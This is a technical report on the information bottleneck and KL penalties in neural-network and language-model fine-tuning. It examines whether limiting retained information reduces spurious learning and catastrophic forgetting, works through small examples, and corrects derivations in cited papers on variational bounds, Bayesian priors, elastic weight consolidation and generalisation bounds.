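# The information bottleneck as an explanation of why limiting what a network retains can reduce spurious learning and forgetting

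## What the information bottleneck is and what it is said to explain

The information bottleneck is the principle from information theory that a summary of data should keep whatever helps predict a chosen target and drop the rest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) as a way of compressing signals. Researchers first applied it to deep neural networks in 2015.

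Machine-learning researchers now also use the principle to explain why networks trained under some restraint (regularisation) often perform better on unseen data than unrestrained ones. The restraint may help by leaving less room for accidental detail. More recently, researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models, where the restraint is often a penalty on departing from the model's original behaviour. Advocates hope that the model will pick up fewer irrelevant patterns from the new training data and lose less of what it could already do.

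### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

*Entropy*, H(A), measures how uncertain a variable A is before anyone observes it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information*, I(A;B), measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. It equals H(B) − H(B|A), the uncertainty about B before A is known minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a report of a fair coin toss is wrong 11% of the time, it carries about half a bit of information about the toss.

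*KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. A 90/10 split between two words lies 0.53 bits from a 50/50 split. The order matters, so a 50/50 split lies 0.74 bits from a 90/10 split. Papers that use natural logarithms report all these quantities in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

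The mutual information I(X;Z) is a KL divergence averaged over inputs. For each input x, the divergence measures how far the distribution of Z given x is from the overall distribution of Z. This is why a KL term in a training objective can sometimes limit the information Z carries about X.

### The objective

A *representation*, Z, is the set of internal activations that a network computes from an input X and uses to predict a target Y. In the 1999 work of Tishby and colleagues, Z was a code for a signal, and speech was a leading example. A transcript has an entropy orders of magnitude lower than the sound wave, so one can compress a recording very far without losing a word. The standard theory of lossy compression requires someone to choose a distortion function, a rule for how bad each error is, so it does not by itself lead to the transcript. Tishby and colleagues replaced that rule with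 a second variable, Y, which determines what information is relevant. Accent and pitch are irrelevant if Y is the transcript, but they are much of what matters if Y is the speaker's identity.

With a price β on every bit kept about the input, the objective reads:

> maximise I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

Tishby and colleagues put the multiplier on the other term, minimising I(X;Z) minus a multiplier times I(Z;Y). Their multiplier is therefore 1/β in this report's notation, and a large value means a lenient bottleneck. Many later papers follow their convention, so readers can easily mistake a "high β" for a strict bottleneck when it is a lenient one.

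Two older terms from statistics describe the objective's aim. A representation is *sufficient* if it holds all the input's information about the target, that is, if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). It is *minimal* if, among all sufficient representations, it keeps the least information about the input. Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) points out that a copy of the input is sufficient. Ignoring irrelevant detail is just as easy, since a constant output does so completely. Achieving both is harder, and most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. The bottleneck therefore relaxes the requirement by allowing Z to be random and to lose some information about Y if this sufficiently reduces the information it keeps about X.

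The 1999 paper also derived the form of the solution. At the optimum, the probability that an input x receives a code z falls exponentially with the KL divergence between the distribution of Y given x and the distribution of Y given z. Inputs that imply the same thing about Y therefore share codes, however different they look otherwise. The use of KL divergence as the measure of error follows from the derivation and was not assumed in advance.

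### An input of eleven bits

Suppose an input consists of eleven independent fair bits. One of them fixes the label, and the other ten are random and have no bearing on it. The input then has 11 bits of entropy and the label has 1. A full copy of the input keeps 11 bits, and the minimal sufficient representation keeps 1. Both predict the label perfectly. The objective separates them only through the price:

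| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Score at β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | −4.5 | −12.2 |
| Label bit only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| The ten random bits | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −5 | −12 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the penalty weight on I(X;Z) is zero, the copy and the label bit score equally. At any weight between 0 and 1, the label bit scores higher. Above 1, the best representation is a constant, and the network can no longer predict anything. This limit holds beyond this example because Z gets its information about Y only through X. I(Z;Y) therefore can never exceed I(X;Z), so with a weight above 1 every informative representation scores below zero.

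As the penalty on retained information rises, the best representation in the example jumps from the label bit straight to the constant. A representation that passes on the label bit half the time and is otherwise blank holds half a bit about the input and half a bit about the label. That is the most label information that half a bit about the input allows, yet at every penalty this representation scores exactly half of what the label bit scores. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, proved the general result that when the input fully determines the label, varying β does not trace out the whole trade-off between compression and prediction. They found that the problem persists approximately when the label is nearly determined, and demonstrated it on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. In much ordinary image classification,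 the image fully or nearly determines the label.

When the target is noisy, the bottleneck behaves differently and discards detail in stages. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) works through the case in which X and Y are jointly Gaussian, where the best Z is a noisy projection of the input onto a few directions. A direction is dropped once β, the weight on compression, exceeds the share of that direction's variance that Y accounts for. In the paper's example with four directions, those shares are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so the weakest direction is dropped at β = 0.1, and above 0.9 Z contains only noise. Even the weakest direction helped a little in predicting Y, so with a noisy target the bottleneck gives up some predictive information along with irrelevant detail.

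### From signals to deep networks to fine-tuning

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks. Each layer of a simple feedforward network receives only the previous layer's output, so later layers cannot recover information about Y that an earlier layer has lost. They wrote that each layer also compresses its input, "hopefully eliminating only irrelevant information". They therefore proposed judging every layer by the two quantities in the objective.

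They also gave a reason to compress, even though a full copy of the input predicts just as well when the true distribution is known. A representation that keeps I bits about the input has roughly 2 to the power I distinguishable states, and the learner has to estimate how the label behaves in each from a finite training set. In the eleven-bit example, the full copy has 2,048 states, so a training set of 100 examples leaves at least 1,948 of them empty. A representation that keeps only the label bit has two states, with about 50 examples in each. From bounds based on this kind of counting, Tishby and Zaslavsky concluded that compression is necessary for generalisation, which is a stronger claim than a worst-case bound can support. Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv later claimed that networks compress spontaneously in a second phase of training, but other researchers dispute this.

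Around the same time, it became possible to train networks on the objective. The 1999 solution requires the joint distribution of X and Y, which nobody has for photographs or text. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy survey three groups who concurrently got around this with approximations suited to ordinary gradient-based training. The best known of these, the variational information bottleneck, replaces I(X;Z) with a KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution, which is never smaller than I(X;Z).

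Language models came later, and researchers have placed the bottleneck at several points in them:

- Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, apply it to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They compare the result to an MP3 file, which leaves out frequencies that people cannot hear.
- Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, take Z to be the chain of reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Good reasoning, on this view, is informative about the answer and leans little on the particulars of the prompt. Their method gained about two points on average on three sets of competition mathematics problems.
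- *Reasoning as Compression* (2026) uses a conditional version, which counts only what the reasoning adds once the query is known.

The application that matters most here is to *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a new and usually much smaller dataset. The *reference model* is the model as it stood before fine-tuning. A *KL penalty* is an extra term in the training loss:

> task loss + λ × KL(fine-tuned model's output probabilities ‖ reference model's output probabilities)

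If the reference model gives two candidate words even odds and the fine-tuned model gives them 90/10, the term adds 0.53λ to the loss, in bits. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes moving away from the reference model (several papers call it β, but it is not the β in the bottleneck objective). A high λ keeps the model near its starting point, which also limits *plasticity*, meaning how much the model improves on the new task. Such penalties are common when developers train language models by reinforcement learning, and less common in supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates given answers. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) argue for using them there too, and interpret the penalty as an information bottleneck that teaches the model to ignore incidental wording in the prompt.

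### Four claims in a chain

Incidental wording is an instance of a *spurious feature*: one that helps on the training data but has no stable relation to the target. If every positive review in a small training set happens to mention the weekend, a network may learn that "weekend" means praise. The bottleneck account of why restraint helps against this, and against forgetting, comes to four claims:

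1. A penalty limits how much information the network retains.
2. The information it loses is the irrelevant part.
3. Losing that part reduces the learning of spurious features.
4. The same limit protects the abilities the network had before.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. The eleven-bit input is enough to show where the gaps are.

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved a result that supports the step from less information to less irrelevant information. They define a nuisance N as anything that affects the input X but is independent of the target Y, and show that I(Z;N) is at most I(X;Z) − I(X;Y) for any sufficient representation Z. In the example, the full copy may hold up to 11 − 1 = 10 bits of nuisance, and the label bit can hold none. But the theorem assumes sufficiency. A representation that keeps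 one of the random bits and drops the label bit also holds only 1 bit about the input, and it is useless for predicting the label. The penalty makes the representation small, but the rest of training has to ensure that it keeps the label bit.

The argument has a subtler gap when it is applied to spurious features. Achille and Soatto want to remove nuisances from the representation so that the classifier on top cannot overfit to accidental correlations between nuisances and labels. With only five training examples, the chance that at least one of the ten random bits matches the label every time is about 27 per cent. A classifier working from the full copy could rely on that bit, while one working from the label bit alone could not. But the representation has to be learned from the same five examples, where the coincidental bit and the label bit both predict the label perfectly and take the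 same amount of information to keep. The proof covers features that are independent of the target, but the harmful features are the ones that look informative in the training data.

The last claim does not follow from the other three. Suppose the network had previously learned a task that depends on one of the ten random bits. That bit is irrelevant to the new task, so the minimal sufficient representation drops it, and the network loses the old ability. A bottleneck defined by the new target alone can therefore cause the forgetting it is supposed to prevent. If a KL penalty protects older abilities, the likelier reason is that it ties the model to a reference model that still has them. Riemer and colleagues make the two arguments separately. They justify the protection of old abilities by treating the original model as a Bayesian prior, a starting belief that new data must outweigh, and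 use the bottleneck only for spurious features.

### Two meanings of "retain" and two of "forget"

The first claim is also ambiguous, because a network can retain information about two different things. It can retain information about its current input, which I(X;Z) measures, or about its training data, which is what the weights or outputs reveal about the particular examples used in training. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) make this distinction in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* They treat the weights as a representation of past data, which nobody will need to predict again, and the activations as a representation of future inputs.

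The amount of information a network's activations hold about an input can differ enormously from the amount its weights hold about the training data. If an engineer sets a network's weights by hand, before collecting any data, so that it copies its input, the network retains all 11 bits about each input and nothing about any training set. A network that has memorised arbitrary yes-or-no labels for a thousand training inputs holds about a thousand bits about the training data in its weights, but its final output holds at most 1 bit about the input it is given. Achille and Soatto observed that the amount of information a network needs in its weights to fit random labels rises in proportion to the size of the dataset. Using their own measure of the information in the weights, Achille and colleagues show that limiting it also limits the information in the activations, but the reverse does not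 hold. A paper that reports "less information retained" therefore needs to specify whether the information is about the input or the training data.

"Forget" is also ambiguous. In the title of Conklin and colleagues' paper, *Learning is Forgetting*, it means discarding details of the data that do not help prediction. This is *input compression*, a fall in I(X;Z), which is good on the bottleneck account. *Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In language models, according to *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), the damage can extend beyond accuracy on particular tasks to robustness, reasoning and even safety behaviour. Riemer and colleagues trace catastrophic forgetting to a mismatch between the new data and the old. In their account, the longer training continues on the new data alone, the less likely each further step is to suit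 the earlier tasks.

A network may still have an ability it seems to have lost. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, study cases in which fine-tuning on new facts makes recall of old facts collapse, then recover while training continues on new facts alone, and only later decline for good. In a pre-trained language model, they restored old facts by removing a single direction from each weight update. They call the recoverable kind of forgetting "spurious forgetting", a term unrelated to spurious features. On their account, the old facts become unreachable together, which can be undone, while individual facts are also gradually lost, and only this gradual loss counts as catastrophic. Both appear as the same drop in a test score taken straight after fine-tuning.

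## Which information a KL penalty limits

The claim that a KL penalty trains a language model to ignore incidental wording rests on an inequality that Alemi, Fischer and colleagues derived in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016). The inequality is valid only when the reference distribution does not depend on the input. The usual fine-tuning penalty does not meet this condition, and it instead limits how much the model's outputs reveal about the fine-tuning data.

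### The variational bound

Computing I(X;Z) requires the distribution of the representation for one input, p(z|x), and its distribution over all inputs, p(z). A network that adds noise to its activations gives p(z|x) directly, but p(z) is an average over every possible input. Alemi and colleagues replaced p(z) with a distribution they chose, r(z), which was a standard Gaussian in their experiments on handwritten digits.

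To see what the substitution does, take one input x and one representation z that the network produces from it, and split a logarithm in two:

> log [p(z|x) / r(z)] = log [p(z|x) / p(z)] + log [p(z) / r(z)]

Now average both sides over inputs and over the network's noise. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from r. The first term on the right becomes I(X;Z), by definition. The second term contains z but not x, so its average is the KL divergence between p(z) and r(z). The result is exact:

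> average KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) = I(X;Z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z))

A KL divergence is never negative, so the left side is at least I(X;Z). If training reduces the left side to 2 bits, the representation keeps at most 2 bits of information about the input.

The bound can be loose. Suppose Z is the label bit from the eleven-bit example, so that I(X;Z) is 1 bit. If r assigns the two values equal probability, the average KL is also 1 bit. If r assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the average KL is 1.74 bits. The extra 0.74 bits is the KL divergence of Z's 50/50 split from r's 90/10 split. It arises because the network uses the two values in different proportions from r, and it doesn't depend on how much the network keeps about the input.

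A similar substitution works for I(Z;Y), the other half of the objective. A decoder network predicts the target from z, and its log-probability for the correct target, plus the constant H(Y), gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y). The training loss is then the usual prediction loss plus β times the KL term, with β in the same place as in the objective used here.

The derivation used the independence of r from the input only to drop x from the second term. If the reference were r(z|x), that term would be the average of log [p(z) / r(z|x)], which is not a KL divergence and can be negative. The average KL could then fall below I(X;Z), even to zero.

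### A reference model that receives the prompt

In their bottleneck argument, Riemer and colleagues interpret the prediction loss as increasing the information the model holds about the answer. Citing Alemi and colleagues, they treat the KL penalty as an upper bound on the information the model holds about the prompt. They describe protection against spurious knowledge as an added benefit of the penalty, and suggest that this protection is why a light penalty slightly improved learning of the new task in their experiments.

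The penalty in their formula compares the fine-tuned model's output probabilities for a prompt x with the original model's output probabilities *for the same x*. Because this reference depends on the input, the bound does not apply.

The KL penalty can fail as an upper bound on how much information the answer carries about the prompt. Suppose every prompt contains one of eight equally likely codewords, and the original model copies the codeword into its answer. If fine-tuning leaves the model unchanged, the penalty is zero, even though the answer carries 3 bits about the prompt. The penalty can also be infinite for a model that ignores the prompt and writes one of the eight codewords at random. Its answers carry no information about the prompt, but it often writes codewords to which the original model gave zero probability for that prompt.

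Real models are never quite so certain. Let the original model copy the right codeword 99% of the time and spread its errors evenly over the other seven. The figures, in bits, are:

| Fine-tuned model | Information about the codeword | Penalty when the reference receives the prompt | Penalty when the reference picks a codeword at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the codeword, as the original does | 2.89 | 0 | 2.89 |
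| Writes the next codeword on the list, equally reliably | 2.89 | 9.33 | 2.89 |
| Ignores the prompt and writes any codeword | 0 | 5.27 | 0 |

The penalty tracks the information in every row when the reference does not receive the prompt, but with the usual reference it tracks how far the model's behaviour has moved. The first two models keep the same amount of information about the prompt, yet their penalties under the usual reference are 0 and 9.33 bits. The model that has discarded the most information, which a bottleneck should favour, has a larger penalty than the model that has discarded nothing.

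A second slip is to treat a limit on outputs as a limit on internal activations. Riemer and colleagues write that the penalty reduces the information between the prompt and the model's "internal state", but the penalty acts on output probabilities. A model computes its outputs from its activations, so the activations always hold at least as much information about the prompt as the outputs do. Even if the penalty did limit the information in the outputs, the activations could still hold more.

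### The source cited for the missing step

For the statement about the internal state, Riemer and colleagues cite Lei and colleagues, who treat the written chain of reasoning as the representation and reach a different conclusion. They start with the mutual information between prompt and reasoning, which is the entropy of the reasoning overall minus its entropy once the prompt is known. They then assume that the overall distribution of reasoning, averaged across prompts, stays fixed throughout training. The first entropy is then constant, so the only way to reduce the information is to raise the second, which means making the model's prediction of each next word less certain given the prompt.

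A further inequality replaces the information between reasoning and answer with another entropy, that of each word given both the prompt and the correct answer. Estimating it would require the model to generate extra text with the answer in view, which takes a lot of compute. Lei and colleagues therefore approximate the combination of the two entropies with the *advantage*, a quantity that reinforcement learning often computes anyway, which estimates how much better a word is than the alternatives at that point. The resulting method encourages uncertainty at words with a positive advantage and discourages it at words with a negative one. It uses no reference model, and they report training without a KL penalty.

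The method relies heavily on the assumption that the overall distribution is fixed, but nothing in the training objective keeps it fixed. Suppose a model starts to open its reasoning with either "First" or "To begin", at random and regardless of the prompt. The entropy of the reasoning given the prompt rises by one bit, which the method would count as compression. But the overall entropy also rises by one bit, so the reasoning contains exactly as much information about the prompt as before.

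The paper's only KL divergence from the initial model is in an appendix. It compares distributions over weights, and Lei and colleagues use it to bound how much the trained weights reveal about the training set, not the prompt. The printed lemma also needs repair, because it treats the trained weights as a single point, which is infinitely far in KL divergence from the Gaussian used as the reference. The finite formula they give instead turns negative when the Gaussian is narrow and the weights have hardly moved, but mutual information cannot be negative. Adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, with the same width σ as the reference, would fix this, and the bound would become the squared distance the weights moved divided by 2σ².

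### Information about the fine-tuning data

The original model receives the prompt but has not been trained on the fine-tuning dataset, so by the same algebra, the penalty limits information about that dataset.

Let D be the fine-tuning dataset, X the prompt, and Y, for this purpose, the answer the model writes, whether or not it is correct. Different datasets would have produced different fine-tuned models. Average the output probabilities of all those models for a given prompt and call the result the average model. Splitting the logarithm as before, with the average model in the middle, gives:

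> average KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) = I(D;Y|X) + average KL(average model ‖ original)

The term I(D;Y|X) measures how much someone who already knows the prompt can learn from the answer about which dataset the model was trained on. The average KL is an upper bound on this term if the original model was fixed before the dataset was drawn.

Suppose four equally likely datasets each teach a different answer to one question, and the original model gives each answer a probability of one quarter. If a model learns its dataset's answer perfectly, its KL divergence from the original model is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its answer also identifies which of the four datasets it was trained on, which is 2 bits of information. If the penalty holds the divergence to 1 bit, the model can give the taught answer a probability of at most about 81%. When the original model starts with a preference, say 70% for one answer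 and 10% for each of the others, the divergence after full learning is 2.62 bits on average. The answer still carries 2 bits of information about the dataset, and the other 0.62 bits come from overcoming the original preference.

The KL penalty for learning a lesson depends on how surprising the original model finds it, not on whether it is true. If the original model gave an answer a probability of one in four, the penalty for learning it is 2 bits, and if the probability was one in a thousand, the penalty is about 10 bits. A fact and a typing error that the original model found equally probable get the same penalty. A KL penalty therefore helps against spurious lessons to the extent that the original model already finds them less plausible than the true ones. It also penalizes a correct lesson more heavily if the lesson is surprising.

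A limit on information about the training data is still useful, and several generalisation theorems rely on one. But it limits learning in general, and it has two restrictions. First, it describes a training procedure averaged over the datasets that might have come up, so we can infer little from it about any one run. Second, it covers only the prompts on which the trainer computes the penalty. Riemer and colleagues compute it on the fine-tuning prompts, so a small penalty does not guarantee small changes in answers to other prompts.

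### References that lack one variable

Both results follow one rule. A KL penalty bounds the information that the trained model uses and the reference lacks:

| Reference | What it lacks | What the average KL bounds |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed distribution, as in Alemi and colleagues | The whole input | I(X;Z) |
| The original model, given the prompt | The fine-tuning data | I(D;Y\|X) |
| A policy that knows the situation but not the goal | The goal | Information about the goal in the action, given the situation |

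A language model can serve as a reference of the first kind if it does not receive the prompt. *Reasoning as Compression* uses a frozen base model in this way. The base model assigns each word of the reasoning a probability based on the preceding words but not the question, and training penalizes the model more for less probable words. This penalty is never less than the KL divergence, so it still bounds the information between prompt and reasoning. If the reference instead gives every word equal probability, the penalty depends only on length. At matched lengths, models trained with the language-model reference scored between 1.6 and 3.9 points higher on mathematics than models trained with the uniform one.

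That paper also identifies a limit of such a bottleneck in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The model can still attend directly to the prompt when it writes its final answer, so incidental wording in the prompt can still affect the answer even when the chain of reasoning is compressed.

The third row comes from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is a rule that gives probabilities for an agent's next action. In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reach varying goals while penalising how much information their actions carried about the goal. The exact penalty is the average KL divergence of the agent's policy from a default policy, which is the average of the agent's own behaviour over all goals in the same situation. Since that average is often impractical to compute, they gave the agent an internal code for the goal and penalised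 the code's KL divergence from a fixed Gaussian. The agent's actions depend on the goal only through this code, so by the inequality, limiting the information about the goal in the code also limits it in the actions.

Such an agent can act the same way in a corridor whatever its goal is, but at a junction its action has to depend on the goal, which incurs the penalty. Goyal and colleagues trained agents in mazes of two rooms and tested them in mazes of ten small rooms. The agent with the bottleneck solved nearly all of them, while an ordinary agent solved fewer than half. The ordinary agent also lacked the internal code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

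*Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) tested the choice of reference more directly. Its agents controlled simulated bodies, and the reference was a default policy trained alongside the agent. In the most successful version, the default policy received only information about the body, such as joint angles, and nothing about the task. It learned to walk, so the KL penalty discouraged the agent from departing from ordinary walking. When a four-legged body had to reach a series of targets, the KL divergence stayed low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the body had to stop and turn.

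When the default policy receives everything the agent receives, it can in principle copy the agent exactly, so Galashov and colleagues expected it to regularise less meaningfully. On the target-reaching task, the restricted default policy did better than a recent copy of the agent's own policy. It helped in difficult settings, with complex bodies and rare rewards, but otherwise had little or no effect.

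In one of their comparisons, however, the reference was a fully informed expert, a policy already trained on the same task, and it sped up learning considerably. The expert lacked no information, so there was no bottleneck. The agent learned faster because the reference already contained a solution. A frozen language model may help in fine-tuning for a similar reason, since it receives the whole prompt and already has the abilities that the penalty is supposed to protect.

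The rule also gives a condition under which the conclusion of Riemer and colleagues would hold. We can divide each prompt into one feature, such as the word "weekend" in a review, and everything else. If the original model's answer does not depend on that word given the rest, the original model is a reference that lacks the word. The average penalty is then at least the information that the word adds about the fine-tuned model's answer, so every bit of new reliance on "weekend" adds at least λ bits to the loss. This protection depends on the original model not using the word. If the original model already associates "weekend" with praise, the penalty preserves that association.

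The guarantee is also weakest where it is most needed, because it covers only the information that the word adds to the rest of the review. Suppose the word appears in every favourable review in the fine-tuning data and in no unfavourable one. A model that relies on the word then gives the same answers on all the training prompts as a model that relies on the reviewer's actual opinion, and both receive the same penalty.

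### The penalty as a prior

Riemer and colleagues make a separate argument about forgetting that treats the original model as a prior and does not depend on a bottleneck. Bayes' rule combines a prior belief about the weights with the likelihood of the new data. They take the prior probability of a model to be proportional to exp(−λ × KL), where KL is its divergence from the original model. The original model is then the most probable one before any new data arrive, and the probability of other models falls exponentially with their divergence. Maximising the likelihood times the prior is equivalent to minimising the prediction loss plus the KL penalty.

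For small changes this prior has a simple shape. Write Δ for the change in the weights. The KL divergence is zero when Δ is zero and cannot be negative, so it has a minimum there and no linear term. The first term that survives is quadratic:

> KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

Here F is the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to each weight and each pair of weights. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) gives the usual calculation, which multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of each answer with respect to the weights by its transpose, then averages over the data. The diagonal entry for one weight is the average squared gradient for that weight. Strictly, the approximation above requires the answers to come from the model's own probabilities rather than from the dataset, but the result is the same if the model fits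 the data.

A model with a single weight can test the formula. Suppose the weight is the log-odds of one word against another, and the two words start out equally likely, so F is 0.25. Raising the weight by 0.5 moves the probabilities to about 62/38. The formula gives a divergence of 0.031 nats, and the exact value is 0.030. For a move to 90/10, the formula gives 0.60 nats but the exact value is 0.37, so the approximation is accurate only for small changes.

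Riemer and colleagues print this step with inconsistent factors. They first give the KL divergence as ΔᵀFΔ, without the ½, which would double the 0.031 in the example. They then write the log-prior as −(λ/2)ΔᵀFΔ, which is correct but does not follow from the line before. Finally they give the covariance of the resulting Gaussian as ½F⁻¹, with no λ in it. The consistent version is:

> KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ, log-prior ≈ −(λ/2) ΔᵀFΔ + constant, covariance = (1/λ) F⁻¹

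With λ at 0.01, one of the values they tested, this prior allows 200 times the printed variance. If the covariance did not include λ, strengthening the penalty would not strengthen the prior, even though λ is meant to control the prior's strength. The inverse also exists only if every change to the weights alters some output. In large networks, many weight changes alter no output, and the prior is flat in those directions.

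The slips leave their qualitative argument intact, but the way the penalty scales with the amount of data is more awkward. A likelihood multiplies over examples, so a Bayesian prior matters less as data accumulate. But Riemer and colleagues' training objective *averages* the loss over examples and adds λ times the average KL. Multiplying by the number of examples, N, to recover the likelihood gives the prior a weight of Nλ. If λ is fixed, the pull towards the original model grows in proportion to the data, and no amount of evidence outweighs it. A developer may well want that, but it means the penalty doesn't behave like a Bayesian prior.

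The quadratic form connects the penalty to an older remedy for forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced *elastic weight consolidation*. After a network has learned task A, their method takes what the data for A implied about the weights and uses it as the prior for task B. It approximates that prior by a Gaussian centred on the weights learned for A, and keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. The loss for task B then gains a term for each weight:

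> (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (change in weight i)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the term to a spring that holds each weight near its old value, with a stiffer spring for weights that matter more to task A. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the full-matrix version, (λ/2)ΔᵀFΔ, which has the same form as the corrected log-prior above but the opposite sign. Galashov and colleagues likewise describe elastic weight consolidation as a second-order expansion of a KL penalty.

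Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that a penalty on changing a network's weights worked better when its strength varied from weight to weight. They trained one network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With no penalty, the network lost the first task as it learned the second. An equal penalty on every weight preserved much of the first task but left the network too rigid to learn the second properly. Weighting the penalty by Fisher information allowed the network to learn the second task without losing the first. They also tested agents on sets of ten Atari games, where the top score of 10 meant human level or better on every game. The total score of an agent without the penalty stayed below 1, while an agent with the Fisher-weighted penalty learned to play several games.

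The two methods are related, but their Fisher matrices come from different data. Elastic weight consolidation computes its matrix F on the old task, so F measures which weights matter for the old task. The penalty of Riemer and colleagues is computed on the fine-tuning prompts, so its implied F measures which weights affect the answers to those prompts. Suppose that for some direction in weight space, F is 0.01 on the fine-tuning prompts and 4 on the old ones. A change of size 1 in that direction adds about 0.005 nats to the KL divergence that the penalty measures, but it shifts the answers to old prompts by about 2 nats.

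Gradient descent does not push the weights toward changes that leave every answer to the new prompts the same, which rules out the most extreme cases. The abilities at risk are those that share weights with the new task but are barely exercised by its prompts. The Bayesian argument supports much less protection for these abilities than the comparison with elastic weight consolidation suggests. Computing the KL penalty on prompts from the old tasks would provide most of the missing protection, but a developer would first have to know which abilities to protect and collect prompts that exercise them.

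## What the generalisation theorems prove

Theorists have proved that if a trained model retains little information about the particular examples in its training set, its error on new data cannot be much higher than its error on that training set. The difference between the two errors is the *generalisation gap*. Limiting what a representation keeps about its input does not give the same guarantee unless the proof also restricts what the network learned from the data.

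### Information about the training set

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved the basic result:

> average gap ≤ √(2σ² · I(S;W) / n)

Here S is the training set, n is the number of examples in it, and W is the trained model's weights. I(S;W) is the information, in nats, that the weights contain about the training set. The number σ describes how widely the loss on one example can vary, and is at most ½ for a loss between 0 and 1. The average is over all possible training sets. The examples must be drawn independently from the same distribution as the test data.

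For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound becomes √(I(S;W)/2n). With 10,000 examples, a model that holds 50 nats of information about its training set has an average gap of at most 0.05, and one that holds 5,000 nats has an average gap of at most 0.5. At 20,000 nats, or about 2.9 bits per example, the bound reaches 1 and is no longer informative, because the gap can never be larger than 1.

The proof compares each model's average error on its own training set with its average error on an independent one, which is its test error. I(S;W) measures how far the real pairs of model and dataset are from pairs in which the dataset is independent of the model. If I(S;W) is small, the average error on the real training set must be close to the test error.

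A small I(S;W) guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but it doesn't guarantee a low test error. A model that doesn't depend on its training data has I(S;W) = 0 and no gap, but on a balanced yes-or-no task it is wrong half the time. Test error is the sum of training error and the gap, and Xu and Raginsky point out that a learner generally cannot minimise both at once.

High information does not imply a large generalisation gap either. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that if training is deterministic and both the data and the weights are continuous, I(S;W) is infinite, so the bound does not limit the gap. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) tightened the bound by measuring the information about each example separately. For instance, the exact average of 10,000 independent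 Gaussian measurements contains infinite information about the whole dataset but only roughly 0.00005 nats about any one measurement.

### Information in a representation

A bottleneck limits I(X;Z), which is a different quantity. In 2019 Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conjectured that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

> √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n)

The reasoning relied on counting distinguishable states, as Tishby and Zaslavsky had done. But it requires the encoder, the part of the network that turns X into Z, to be fixed before the training data arrive. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found a counterexample for encoders learned from the same data.

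A lookup table is a counterexample to the conjecture. Suppose every image's label is a coin flip, and the encoder stores the labels of 10,000 training images in a table. It outputs the stored label for any image in the table and 0 for every other image. Training error is zero, and error on new images is 50%. New images almost never match the table, so Z is nearly always 0 and I(X;Z) is close to zero. With δ at 0.05, the conjecture would limit the gap between the two errors to about 0.02, but the actual gap is 0.5.

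Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, added the missing term. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is:

> gap ≲ √((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n)

I(φ;S) is the information that the weights of the encoder φ contain about the training set S. For the lookup table this is at least 10,000 bits, or about 6,900 nats. That makes the expression at least 0.83, so it no longer contradicts the real gap. The other term, I(X;Z|Y), measures only the information the representation keeps about the input beyond the label. In the earlier eleven-bit example, it is 10 bits for the full copy and zero for the label bit.

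If the encoder was trained on other data, I(φ;S) is zero and the bottleneck term is enough to bound the generalisation gap. This applies when a developer freezes a pre-trained network and trains only a few new layers on top. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the encoder, so I(φ;S) has to be included again. Kawaguchi and colleagues expect it to be smaller than in training from scratch, because a pre-trained encoder depends less on the new data.

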